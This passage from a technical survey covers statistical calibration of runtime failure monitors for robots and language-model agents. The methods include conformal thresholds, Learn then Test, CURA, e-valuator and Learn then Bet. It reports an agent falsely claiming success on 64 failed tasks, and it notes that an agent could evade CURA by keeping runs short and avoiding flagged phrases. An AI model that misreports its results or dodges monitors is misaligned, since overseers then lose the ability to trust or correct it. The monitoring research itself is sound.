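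*Learn then Test* (2021) gets the same kind of guarantee from a sequence of tests. The designer lists candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration runs, then tests them one at a time, starting with the highest. A candidate passes if the number of runs that exceed it would be improbably low for a threshold whose true false-alarm rate was above the limit. Testing stops at the first candidate that fails, and the designer uses the last one that passed.

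Suppose none of the 99 runs exceeds 0.95, one exceeds 0.90 and three exceed 0.85. The p-values are 0.6%, 3.9% and 26%, so the designer chooses 0.90.

Running many tests normally requires a stricter standard for each one, but *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) explains that testing in a fixed order avoids this. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad candidate passes its test. The calibration runs don't affect which candidate that is, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing.

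For the 99 runs, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Calibration runs above the threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 4 | 5% | 44% |
| Binomial bound | 1 | 2% | 3.9% |
| Learn then Test | at most 1 | at most 2% | at most 3.9% |

The last two are nearly the same here because the monitor has only one setting, and raising it can only reduce false alarms. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses the same binomial calculation for both. Learn then Test is more useful when the designer is also choosing another setting, such as the length of a smoothing window, because a longer window might raise or lower the false-alarm rate.

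The binomial bound's confidence guarantee requires at least 59 successful runs for a 5% false-alarm limit, compared with 19 for split conformal prediction. With 999 runs, the bound's average false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 3.9%, much closer to the limit.

### New healthy runs have to resemble the old ones

None of these guarantees requires a model of the scores. As Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, only whole runs have to be exchangeable, so the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way. This is a large advantage over an e-process, where the designer has to find bets that do not grow on average in a healthy run.

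In return, the e-process's guarantee covers every kind of healthy run in the null hypothesis, at any length. The calibrated threshold limits false alarms only on average over the mix of runs the designer collected. If 90% of tasks are easy and have a 1% false-alarm rate, the other 10% can have a 41% rate and the average is still 5%. An operator who later gives the agent mostly hard tasks will see far more false alarms than expected. The same happens if new runs are longer than the collected ones.

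When the monitor halts a run during deployment, nobody learns whether that run would have succeeded. If the operator recalibrates using only runs that finished, the data leave out the highest-scoring runs that would have succeeded, and the threshold drops with each recalibration. To avoid this, the operator can let a random sample of runs continue after an alarm, where that is safe.

Calibrating a threshold on successful runs also does not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures. Agia (2026) notes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that such a guarantee would require failed runs as well.

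### Constant thresholds in robot monitors

Agia's monitor is for robots that plan several actions ahead and replan repeatedly. It measures how much consecutive plans differ where they overlap and adds up these differences over the run. A robot that keeps switching between going left and going right around an obstacle therefore gets a high total. The total never falls, so its highest value is always the final one. The proof in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) uses this fact.

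In a simulated task where two robots close a box, Agia set the threshold from 50 successful runs, aiming for 5% false alarms. The monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 6% of healthy runs. It caught only 44% of failures in which the robot acted consistently but made no progress. On a real robot pushing a chair, it caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten healthy runs. The threshold for that test came from ten successful runs, which is too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below 9.1%.

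A total that only grows also tends to be higher in longer runs. Failing robots often keep trying until time runs out, so a monitor can catch them late simply because their runs are longer. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) found that adding up scores over the whole run could improve accuracy but made detection much slower than adding up only the most recent scores.

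Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, monitored a surgical robot on tasks such as picking up a needle and retracting tissue. Their model learns from successful demonstrations to predict the camera image a few steps ahead, given the robot's commands, and the score measures how far the actual image differs from the prediction. The threshold was the highest score in 19 successful runs, the fewest runs that allow a 5% limit on false alarms. With the robot's wrist camera, the main model caught 95.6% of failures with a 2.5% false alarm rate. Averaged over four training seeds, the figures were 93.4% and 4.7%. The alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, counting only failures that the monitor caught.

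Those false-alarm rates agree with the guarantee, but a threshold set from only 19 runs depends heavily on chance. If the threshold is the highest of 19 scores, there is a 38% chance that the actual false-alarm rate is above 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. The 5% limit applies to each camera separately, so if an alarm from either of two cameras halts the robot, the guaranteed limit doubles to 10%.

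Ward and colleagues had even fewer runs. They monitored a two-armed robot plugging in cables in a data centre. They used seven successful runs to set the threshold and seven to test it, and shuffled the runs 32 times. They aimed to let 85% of successful runs pass. Their best scoring method let 88% pass on average and caught 95% of the failures, but the share of successful runs that passed had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across the shuffles. The other methods let 65% to 88% pass on average. They attribute the mismatch with the target to the small number of runs. With seven runs, even a threshold set at the highest score would have a 32% chance of exceeding a 15% false-alarm rate.

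### Thresholds that change during a run

Some scores rise and fall in every healthy run. Suppose a robot's score averages 0.2 (standard deviation 0.05) while it reaches for an object and 0.5 (standard deviation 0.1) while it grasps the object. A constant threshold has to be high enough to allow for the grasp, so it might be 0.8. A score of 0.6 during the reach would not raise an alarm, although it is eight standard deviations above the average for that phase.

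A time-varying band avoids this. *Foresight* (2026) gives the usual construction, which takes the largest standardised deviation from each successful run:

R = highest value, over all steps t, of (score at t − average at t) / spread at t

The designer then finds the threshold q for these R values, just as for the highest scores, and sets

threshold at step t = average at t + q × spread at t

A run crosses the band at some step exactly when its R exceeds q, so each run again contributes only one number, and repeated checking does not raise the false-alarm rate. In the example, q = 3 gives a threshold of 0.35 during the reach and 0.8 during the grasp.

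The guarantee is exact only if the averages and spreads come from different runs than the R values. *Foresight* uses the same runs for both. Those runs lie slightly closer to their own average than a new run would, so the false alarm rate can exceed the limit. *ReAP* (2026) uses two separate sets of runs. It also builds bands that follow the stage of the task instead of elapsed time, which helps when some runs are slower than others.

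The band must come from whole runs. Setting a separate 95% threshold at each timestep looks similar, but it gives every step its own 5% chance of a false alarm, as in the repeated confidence intervals discussed earlier. Römer and colleagues compared the options on three simulated and two real robot tasks. Their monitor raises an alarm only if two scores are both too high. One score measures how unfamiliar the camera images are, and the other how widely the robot's possible next actions are scattered. The results are averages over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%:

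| Threshold | Healthy runs with an alarm | Failures caught | Average alarm time, as a share of the maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying band from whole runs | 16% | 72% | 47% |
| Constant, from whole runs | 13% | 59% | 45% |
| Separate for each timestep | 35% | 91% | 30% |

Römer and colleagues used the separate thresholds for their main results because these gave the best combination of accuracy and early warning. That choice is reasonable if an alarm only alerts a person, but using them to stop the robot would end a third of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

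Even with thresholds from whole runs, the false-alarm rate was two to three times the average limit of 5.5%. One likely reason is that the tests included changed objects and starting positions, while the calibration runs all used the original conditions. Römer and colleagues also trained the unfamiliarity score on the calibration runs, which makes those runs look more normal than new ones. They had only ten calibration runs for the real robots, too few for any limit below 9.1%.

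Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested how well a band works when conditions change. In simulation, they moved the camera up by 10 centimetres partway through the task, and a band made from successful runs under the original conditions still worked well. When a real robot had to fold a towel that started out crumpled, or wipe up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones, many monitors did worse with the original band, and some flagged nearly all the successful runs. A band made from successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but collecting those runs for every change takes time.

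Xu and colleagues add that the flagged runs were often slow or jerky, so perhaps they should count as failures. An operator who cares only whether the towel ends up folded would disagree. The threshold depends on what the designer counted as success when choosing the calibration runs.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a band with robots that follow written instructions, and tests it on tasks that the failure detector did not see in training. The guarantee requires successful runs of the new tasks to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which is doubtful. In the paper's tests, the balanced accuracy of the score that Xu and colleagues favour (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of healthy runs passed) fell from 0.66 on familiar tasks to 0.55 on new ones, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

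### CURA

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) applied Learn then Test to an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent runs on the language model Qwen3.7-plus and attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work such as editing spreadsheets and changing browser settings. It fully solved 290 and failed 71. The agent reported success at the end of 64 of the failed tasks and never reported failure, so an operator could not have relied on its reports.

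CURA combines six signals after each step:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "going in circles"
- the number of tokens it wrote
- how unusual the step was in measures such as its duration and the change on screen
- how far the next screen differed from a prediction
- how its visits were distributed over different screens
- whether it was still reaching new screens

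The monitor standardises these signals, adds them up and feeds the total into a CUSUM. Kumar and colleagues chose the CUSUM's threshold so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of successful runs would trigger an alarm.

At that threshold, CURA caught 30 of the 71 failures (42.3%), a median of 31 steps before the run ended. It also raised an alarm in 19 of the 290 successful runs (6.6%). This rate is below the 10% limit mostly because the limit must be established with confidence, and with 290 runs the binomial test can do that only if no more than 20 trigger an alarm.

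Failed runs averaged 2.4 times as many steps as successful ones, so Kumar and colleagues compared CURA with two simpler monitors. One runs a CUSUM on the token count alone, and the other raises an alarm at a fixed step. Each cell gives the share of failures caught, followed by the false-alarm rate:

| Limit | CURA | Token count | Fixed step | CURA, held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28%, 2.4% | 27%, 2.8% | 18%, 2.8% (step 74) | 24%, 1.9% |
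| 10% | 42%, 6.6% | 34%, 6.9% | 34%, 6.9% (step 40) | 41%, 5.6% |
| 20% | 61%, 15.9% | 38%, 15.9% | 47%, 14.5% (step 26) | 56%, 14.0% |

CURA's advantage is convincing only at the 20% limit, where it caught 43 failures and the simpler monitors caught 27 and 33. At the 10% limit its advantage is six failures out of 71, and at the 5% limit it caught only one more failure than the token count. When Kumar and colleagues ranked finished runs instead, the total token count had an AUROC of 0.802 and a combination of eight signals had 0.828, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of CURA's success therefore comes from detecting runs that have gone on too long.

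The first three columns use the same successful runs that set the thresholds. For the held-out figures, Kumar and colleagues divided the successful runs into three groups, one to train the monitor, one to set the threshold and one to test it, and repeated this 200 times. At the 10% limit, the false-alarm rate in the test group exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the repetitions, in line with the method's stated 95% confidence. At the 5% and 20% limits, the rate exceeded the limit in 2.0% and 6.5% of the repetitions.

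The median warning shrinks from 42 steps at the 5% limit to 19 at the 20% limit because the lower threshold at 20% also catches shorter runs, which have fewer steps left after the alarm. In runs caught at both limits, the alarm at 20% is never later than the alarm at 5%.

Results varied widely between kinds of task. With false alarms limited to 10%, CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, but only two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the word processor and media player. In the runs it missed, the agent typically finished quickly and reported success confidently but incorrectly. The false alarm rate ranged from zero in the image editor to 10.8% on tasks with several applications, which is above the 10% limit because that limit applies to the average across all tasks.

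In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan without visible trouble, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about the document's style. No behavioural signal could have exposed that error. An agent trying to avoid detection could also suppress several of the signals, for example by keeping its runs short and avoiding the listed phrases.

### An anytime-valid version of CURA

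Kumar and colleagues also replaced the CUSUM with a betting martingale, a test supermartingale whose expected value stays constant while the null hypothesis is true. The martingale is computed from conformal p-values, which measure how extreme each step's score is compared with steps from successful runs.

The anytime-valid version raised false alarms in 9.7% of successful runs, which was nearly the whole allowance. Its alarms came earlier than the CUSUM's, but it caught fewer failures.

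Its formal guarantee is also harder to justify. The guarantee requires each p-value to be valid given everything earlier in the run, but unusual steps tend to cluster even in healthy runs. Learn then Test avoids this problem by comparing whole runs.

### Stopping the agent or getting help

To measure the effects of halting, Kumar and colleagues replayed the recorded runs with a lower threshold, at which exactly 10% of successful runs triggered an alarm. Stopping every run at its alarm would have saved 28% of the output tokens, but it would have ended 29 successful runs, reducing the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. A threshold with a 2% false-alarm rate would have saved 18% of the tokens and left 78.7% of tasks solved.

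Kumar and colleagues also tried handing the run to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which could correct the agent or make it plan again. They reran 70 of the failed tasks with the threshold for the 20% limit. The alarm went off in 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. Some would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and they estimated that 13 of the changed outcomes were consistent with chance.

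The 46 successful runs that had triggered an alarm at this threshold received the same treatment, and 38 succeeded again. The total number of solved tasks rose from 290 to 305, whereas stopping at the alarm in the earlier replay would have reduced it to 261. When a monitor is this imprecise, how the system responds to an alarm matters more than improving the detection rate by a few percentage points.

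### A new planner

CURA's threshold did not transfer when the agent changed. When Kumar and colleagues applied the original monitor to runs planned by Claude Opus 5, the false-alarm rate tripled. The signals were still somewhat informative (AUROC 0.717), but successful runs now produced different scores.

Like Dubey's monitor, CURA needs new successful runs after such a change. A 10% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 29 runs, and with exactly 29 the threshold is the highest score among them.

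## Likelihood ratios learned from verifier scores

A threshold calibrated on whole successful runs limits false alarms for any score, so the choice of score mainly affects how many failures the monitor catches and how soon. The likelihood ratio is the log-optimal choice, but computing it requires knowing the distribution of verifier scores in both successful and failing runs. A designer with labelled examples of both can estimate the ratio, as Sadhuka and colleagues do in e-valuator, a method that turns any verifier's scores into a halting rule.

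### From a classifier to a likelihood ratio

The designer first collects complete runs, records the verifier's score after every step, and labels each run by whether its final answer was correct. The designer then uses a random half of these runs to estimate the ratio and the other half to set the threshold.

For each step t, the designer trains a separate classifier on the runs that lasted at least t steps. It reads the scores from step 1 to step t and estimates g, the probability that the run will succeed. Bayes' rule converts g into a likelihood ratio:

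M_t = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

where π is the share of all runs that succeed. Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and after three scores the classifier gives a run a 20% chance. The odds of failure are now 4 to 1. Before the run began they were 2 to 3, so the three scores are 4 × 1.5 = 6 times as probable in a failing run as in a successful one.

Estimating the likelihood ratio directly is easier than estimating two distributions and dividing one by the other, because there is less to fit. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) trained neural networks this way to supply the running ratio for Wald's test. Combining direct ratio estimation with Wald's test was still rare when *The Power of Log-Sum-Exp* (2021) named only two works that had tried it.

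*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) explains that the 2020 method assumes each observation depends only on the last few before it. This assumption lets the method build the ratio from small increments, each comparing a classifier's output with and without the newest observation. E-valuator does not make this assumption, so its classifier for step 20 has to take all 20 scores as input. The late classifiers have the most inputs and the fewest runs to learn from. After the last step at which the data include both outcomes, e-valuator reuses the last classifier.

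The length of a run also counts as evidence, because π is estimated from all runs, while each classifier is trained only on runs that reached its step. If half of all runs succeed but only a fifth of those that reach step 10 do, a run that reaches step 10 with uninformative scores has a ratio of 4. This evidence is legitimate, but some of e-valuator's success may come from measuring elapsed time, as with CURA.

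### Why estimation error breaks the 1/a limit

If the monitor halts the agent when the true likelihood ratio reaches 1/a, Ville's inequality keeps the false-alarm rate per run at or below a. This guarantee doesn't cover an estimated ratio. If the estimate is always c times too high, it reaches 20 when the true ratio is only 20/c, so the limit on the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to c × 5%.

A small error in g can double the ratio. Suppose half of all runs succeed, and a run's true chance of success is 9.1%, or odds of 10 to 1 against. If the classifier estimates 4.8% instead, the odds become 20 to 1 and trigger the alarm. Errors of this size are likely near the threshold because few successful runs get scores that bad, so the classifier has little data to learn from there.

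In a healthy run, the true likelihood ratio's expected next value equals its current value. The estimated ratio may lack this property when each step's classifier is trained separately. It can jump between steps 5 and 6, for example, merely because the two classifiers have different errors, and each such jump gives a healthy run another chance to cross the threshold.

More data shrinks these errors. *The Power of Log-Sum-Exp* proves that its estimates approach the true ratio as the data grow, under conditions that *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* lists, including that the model can represent the true ratio. But a proof about unlimited data does not bound the false-alarm rate of a monitor trained on 300 runs. Sadhuka and colleagues mention a way to get an exact e-process from estimated ratios if the scores at different steps are independent draws from one distribution, but verifier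 scores seldom meet this condition.

### How many successful runs the threshold needs

The designer can fix this by setting the threshold from data instead of treating the estimate as a true likelihood ratio. The designer computes the estimate throughout each successful run in the second half of the data, records its highest value in each run, and applies the binomial bound from the previous section to these values to set the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs, at most a fraction α of future successful runs will trigger an alarm.

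This guarantee is weaker than the one from Ville's inequality because it depends on the calibration runs, but the limit on false alarms holds even if the ratio is estimated poorly. A poor estimate only lowers the detection rate.

To keep the average false-alarm rate within a budget, Sadhuka and colleagues give 90% of the budget to α and 10% to δ. For a 5% budget, α is 4.5% and δ is 0.5%. If a threshold halts 4.5% of successful runs, the chance that none of n calibration runs exceeds it is 0.955^n. That chance must be at most 0.5%, which requires at least 116 runs. With fewer runs, e-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm.

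The same calculation for other budgets gives the second column below. The third column shows how many runs split conformal prediction needs to keep only the average rate within the budget:

| False-alarm budget | Successful runs needed, e-valuator | Successful runs needed, split conformal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 765 | 99 |
| 5% | 116 | 19 |
| 10% | 49 | 9 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 |
| 40% | 8 | 2 |

These runs must all be in the half of the data that sets the threshold, so a 5% budget requires about 232 successful runs in total. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would need more than 900 labelled runs to produce that many. With exactly 116 successful runs in the threshold half, the threshold is the highest value among them, and the average false-alarm rate is below 1%.

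At a 5% budget, e-valuator needs the extra runs to reach 99.5% confidence that the threshold is not too low. Rules of this kind predate language-model monitoring. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) traces them to Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits one type of error when building a classifier.

Sadhuka and colleagues' software offers both thresholds. By default it sets α to 5% and δ to 10%, which requires just 45 successful runs but limits the average false-alarm rate only to 15%. Its sample code for live monitoring halts the agent at 1/α, so an operator who copies it gets the threshold that estimation error undermines.

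### Tests on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six sets of questions with three agents. Aviary and OctoTools answer questions by calling tools, and Claude Sonnet 4 reasons step by step:

| Dataset | Agent | Verifier | Verifier's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | OctoTools | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.70 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process-reward model | 0.69 |
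| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.65 |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process-reward model | 0.62 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.60 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process-reward model | 0.59 |

A process-reward model is a language model trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. Claude Haiku 3.5 output a probability of success after each tool call. Neither was a strong verifier. Sadhuka and colleagues calibrated on 20% of the runs, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits.

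E-valuator kept its average false-alarm rate within the budget on all six datasets. On HotpotQA, with a budget of 40%, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | False alarms | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier (halt when the score falls below 0.4) | 60% | 84% |
| Randomized Ville | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

Randomized Ville uses a halting threshold of 1/a until the last step, when it multiplies the threshold by a random number between 0 and 1. This would keep false alarms within the budget if the true likelihood ratio were known, but with estimated ratios it slightly exceeded the budget on four of the six datasets.

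The comparison with the calibrated raw score is less clear than it looks, because that method halted only 12% of successful runs when it was allowed to halt 40%. Tied scores are the likely cause. A verifier that states its probabilities in words tends to repeat a few round numbers, so there may be no threshold between one that halts 12% of successful runs and one that halts far more than 40%.

Some of e-valuator's advantage remains after allowing for this. If an operator chose randomly between the table's two raw-score thresholds for each run, with the odds set to give 31% false alarms, the detection rate would be 55%, compared with e-valuator's 78%. But few operators would accept a monitor that ends 31% of successful runs, so these figures are more useful for comparing methods than for guiding deployment.

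Many of the alarms on MATH came right after the agent's first step, so the monitor may be recognising hard problems as much as catching mistakes. Replacing the logistic regression classifier with a support vector machine made little difference. Calibrating on only 100 MATH runs also kept false alarms within the budget, but the results varied more. Of those 100, only about 28 successful runs would remain to set the threshold, so the monitor could not raise an alarm at a budget of 10% or less.

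Halting early also saves tokens. On MATH, e-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, but the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%, so it used only about 2% fewer tokens per correct answer than with no monitor. Halting based on the raw, recalibrated or threshold-calibrated verifier scores took more than 98% of the tokens for comparable accuracy, which is more per correct answer than an unmonitored agent uses. The best result on any dataset was 90% of the original accuracy for 80% of the tokens, or 11% fewer tokens per correct answer.

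### One threshold on the raw score

Schirmer and colleagues questioned whether the classifiers are worth the extra work. Their own monitor compares the raw score with a fixed threshold, which they set either to limit the average false-alarm rate or to limit the false-alarm rate with high confidence. They compared these two versions with two versions of e-valuator, the calibrated one and the anytime one, which halts at 1/a. All four monitors used the same scores and calibration runs.

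One test used MATH solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and by Mistral-7B, an older open model that solved 26%. On the Mistral solutions, the anytime version exceeded its limit when that was set to 5% or 10%. Mistral produced few correct solutions, which may have made the ratio harder to estimate. The other three monitors stayed within their limits. The two monitors that limit the rate with high confidence, the single threshold and the calibrated e-valuator, caught about the same share of wrong solutions. On average, the single-threshold monitors raised the alarm about halfway through a solution, and both versions of e-valuator raised it much later.

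The other two tests concerned harmful text. FineHarm is a collection of harmful and harmless answers, and its verifier was a small model trained on FineHarm's training set to spot harm as each token appears. The single-threshold monitors caught the most failures there, nearly all of them. The second collection contains conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and its verifier was Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety model. The calibrated e-valuator caught the most failures in that collection, but no monitor caught 80% of them. The single-threshold monitors caught failures earlier in both collections.

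The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of monitor. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the MATH verifier with Mistral's own token probabilities, which required no extra computation, the detection rate at about 30% false alarms fell from over 90% to around 50%.

### Two ways to average the delay

Sadhuka and colleagues found that on MATH with a 30% budget, e-valuator took 5.5 steps on average to halt a failing run, while every alternative took at least 6.8. One of the alternatives was a calibrated threshold on the raw score. Schirmer and colleagues, by contrast, found that kind of monitor to be faster.

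The two studies measure delay differently. Sadhuka and colleagues measure it in steps, averaged over failing runs, and appear to count an undetected run at its full length, though they do not state this explicitly. Schirmer and colleagues measure the share of the run completed before the alarm, averaged only over detected runs.

Suppose ten failing runs last ten steps each. Monitor A catches four of them at step 2. Monitor B catches the same four at step 2 and four more at step 8:

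| | Average over detected runs | Average over all failing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 2.0 steps | 6.8 steps |
| Monitor B | 5.0 steps | 6.0 steps |

Monitor B is never later than A on the same run, but it looks much slower in the first column because it also catches failures that take longer to show.

This could explain the conflict if e-valuator caught many more failures, but in most of Schirmer and colleagues' tests it did not. For a monitor that detects a share p of failing runs, after an average share d of each detected run, the average over all failing runs is

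1 − p × (1 − d)

A higher p and a lower d both reduce this number. On FineHarm the single threshold was better on both, so it ranks higher by either measure. On MATH, suppose it catches 60% of failures halfway through, which gives an average of 70%. A monitor that raised its alarms 70% of the way through would have to catch every failure to match that average. The ranking could change with the measure only in the conversations scored by Llama Guard, where e-valuator caught more.

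The verifiers probably account for more of the conflict. Both studies used MATH, but Sadhuka and colleagues scored it with an older process-reward model. One low score is enough if a verifier's score drops sharply at the first wrong step, but combining several scores helps if each is noisy. This fits the harmful-text tests, where the single threshold caught more with the specialised verifier and e-valuator caught more with the general one.

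A designer with a good verifier should therefore try the single threshold first. It needs no classifiers and no failing runs for calibration, and all the successful runs can be used to set the threshold. Like any constant threshold, it works less well if scores normally rise or fall during a run.

### Learning readable rules and betting on their average

E-valuator takes the verifier as given. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn the monitor's input too, as yes-or-no rules that a person can read. They asked a language model to propose conditions that a program can check after each step, such as whether the agent has repeated an action that failed. Varying the counts and time windows and adding negations gave 5,356 conditions. A rule holds if all of its conditions hold, and it can have up to eight. The monitor's answer at a step is yes if any of up to eight rules holds.

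A search program then looks for rules whose answers separate past successes from past failures. It tracks the running share of yes answers between steps 50 and 500, taking the highest value for each successful run and the lowest for each failing run. It searches for the widest gap between the two groups, ignoring the worst 10% of successes and the worst 60% of failures. It ignores so many failures because many failing runs look normal.

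In their experiment, the share under the chosen rules was at or below 68% in 31 of 34 successful training runs, and at or above 88% in 59 of 146 failing ones. The midpoint, 78%, became the healthy rate for a bet like the one in the flag example. Each yes multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.065, each no multiplies it by 0.768, and the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 100.

With these numbers, the monitor is slow to raise an alarm. Chen and colleagues allow alarms from step 50, but even if every answer is yes, reaching the threshold of 100 takes 73 steps. An alarm at step 100 requires 95 yes answers, and one at step 200 requires 176.

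The bet in the section on e-processes required the chance of a flag to stay at or below the healthy rate at every step. Here the stake is constant, so it is enough for the average chance of a yes over the steps so far to stay at or below 78%. Clusters of yes answers don't break this condition if quieter stretches offset them. If at most 10% of successful runs break it, the false-alarm rate is at most 11%, which is that 10% plus the 1% the bet allows.

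That condition concerns future runs, but the search picked its rules because they worked well on past ones. Chen and colleagues use all the runs for both search and calibration, rather than setting some aside for calibration, and make two assumptions. The first is that past successful runs are exchangeable with future successful runs, and past failing runs with future failing ones. The second, called stability, is that replacing some training runs with others rarely changes the average chance of a yes by much. They then derive limits on both false alarms and missed failures that hold with a chosen confidence over the training data. They checked the proofs with the proof checker Lean.

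The limits are loose for small samples. With 34 successful training runs and 95% confidence, the simplified formula gives a false-alarm limit of at least 36%, even with a perfectly stable search and without the bet's share. Stability is also hard for an operator to verify.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a coding agent running Ministral 3 8B, a small language model. The agent attempted the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which consist of fixing reported problems in real software. They used 180 runs for learning and 120 for evaluation:

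| | Learning runs | Evaluation runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs halted | 46 of 146 (31.5%) | 29 of 98 (29.6%) |
| Successful runs halted | 1 of 34 (2.9%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
| Tokens saved | 38.8% | 34.5% |

On the evaluation runs, the agent used about 24% fewer tokens per solved task with the monitor than without it. This reduction is much larger than e-valuator's on MATH, mainly because this agent fails more than 80% of the time and its failing runs can be very long.

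The evidence that the monitor can tell failing runs from successful ones is weaker. Three false alarms in 22 runs are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 3% to 35%. If the monitor had picked its 32 halted runs at random, it would have had a 10% chance of halting three or fewer successful runs.

Chen and colleagues compared their monitor only with no early stopping, so their results do not show whether it beats e-valuator. Their data would have been poorly suited to e-valuator, because half of the 34 successful training runs would leave about 17 to set the threshold, too few for any budget below about 23%. A simple step limit would also have been a useful comparison, since the monitor can halt only runs that last at least 73 steps.

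Readable rules make a false alarm easier to diagnose. In one failing run, the agent kept repeating an edit to text that was not in the file, and the monitor halted it at step 73. The monitor also halted a successful run at step 73, although the agent had changed the relevant setting at step 19. The answer had been yes at every step of both runs, so the evidence against them was identical. One of the rules still active in the successful run requires at least two tool errors in the first 20 steps, a condition that later steps cannot undo once it is met.

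## Detection delay, missed failures and the cost of halting

A monitor that demands stronger evidence raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to catch a failure. For a run that fails from its first step, the trade is roughly

average steps to an alarm ≈ ln(1/a) / information per step

where a is the permitted false-alarm rate per run and the information per step is the average rise in the log-likelihood ratio while the run is failing. In the flag example the sum rises by 0.154 per failing step, so the delay is about 20 steps at a = 5%, 30 steps at 1% and 45 steps at 0.1%. Each tenfold cut in false alarms costs ln 10/0.154 = 15 more steps.

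Like Wald's approximation, the formula ignores overshoot, which can only lengthen the delay. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that if the observations are independent draws from one distribution, no valid test that eventually halts every failing run can have a shorter average delay than the right-hand side. For two known flag rates, the proof is short. The false-alarm rate of such a test equals the average, over failing runs, of 1 divided by the likelihood ratio at the alarm. If that average is at most a, the average log-likelihood ratio at the alarm must be at least ln(1/a), because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. By Wald's identity, the average delay is then at least ln(1/a)/0.154 steps.

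If healthy runs can have several flag rates, the one closest to the failing rate determines the minimum detection delay. Suppose the checker flags up to 15% of healthy steps on some tasks instead of 10%. The information per step falls from 0.154 to 0.072, and the minimum delay at a = 5% rises from 20 steps to 42. The delay also rises if the checker flags fewer failing steps. If it flags 20% of them instead of 30%, and 10% of healthy steps, even a bet designed for that rate needs about 67 steps.

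### Runs that end too soon

A monitor that takes an average of 20 steps to detect a failure is little use on a ten-step task. For the flag example, the table shows the share of runs that the one-boundary test halts when they fail from the start. The second figure in each cell is the highest share that any monitor can catch if it reads only these flags and keeps to the same false-alarm limit, even if it decides borderline cases at random. This ceiling comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test for a fixed amount of data.

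| Length of run | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 8% (ceiling 34%) | 0.2% (17%) | 0% (4%) |
| 10 steps | 28% (52%) | 7% (30%) | 1% (11%) |
| 20 steps | 62% (77%) | 35% (56%) | 12% (28%) |

At a limit of 0.1%, the one-boundary test cannot raise an alarm before step 7, and then only if the checker flags all seven steps. Some of the gap between the two figures arises because the guarantee holds at any length, as described earlier. The ceiling comes from the flags, so no choice of method can raise it.

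The same ceilings apply to a late failure, counting only the steps that remain after it begins. In Dubey's outside collection, three or fewer steps remained after most failures began, and the ceiling for three steps at a 5% limit is 26%.

Agent runs are often short. In the four collections that *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used, the average length ranges from 9.3 steps for web browsing to 36.9 for command-line work. To halt failing runs after five steps on average with a 5% limit on false alarms, a verifier would have to supply 0.6 nats of information per step. A verifier that flags 10% of healthy steps would therefore have to flag about 54% of failing ones. On such short tasks, improving the verifier helps more than improving the stopping rule.

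### The methods side by side

The next table compares the main methods on the flag example, with a nominal 5% error limit. The last column shows how many failing steps pass before an alarm when the failure begins after 100 healthy steps.

| Method | What it limits | Main assumption | Delay, failing from the start | Delay, late failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT with two boundaries | False alarms per run (to 5.6%) | Independent steps, both flag rates known | 18 on average to a decision, but accepts 9% of failing runs | Usually no alarm, because monitoring has ended |
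| Likelihood ratio or e-process, threshold 20 | False alarms per run, at any length | In a healthy run, the chance of a flag never exceeds 0.1, whatever came before | 20 | 95 |
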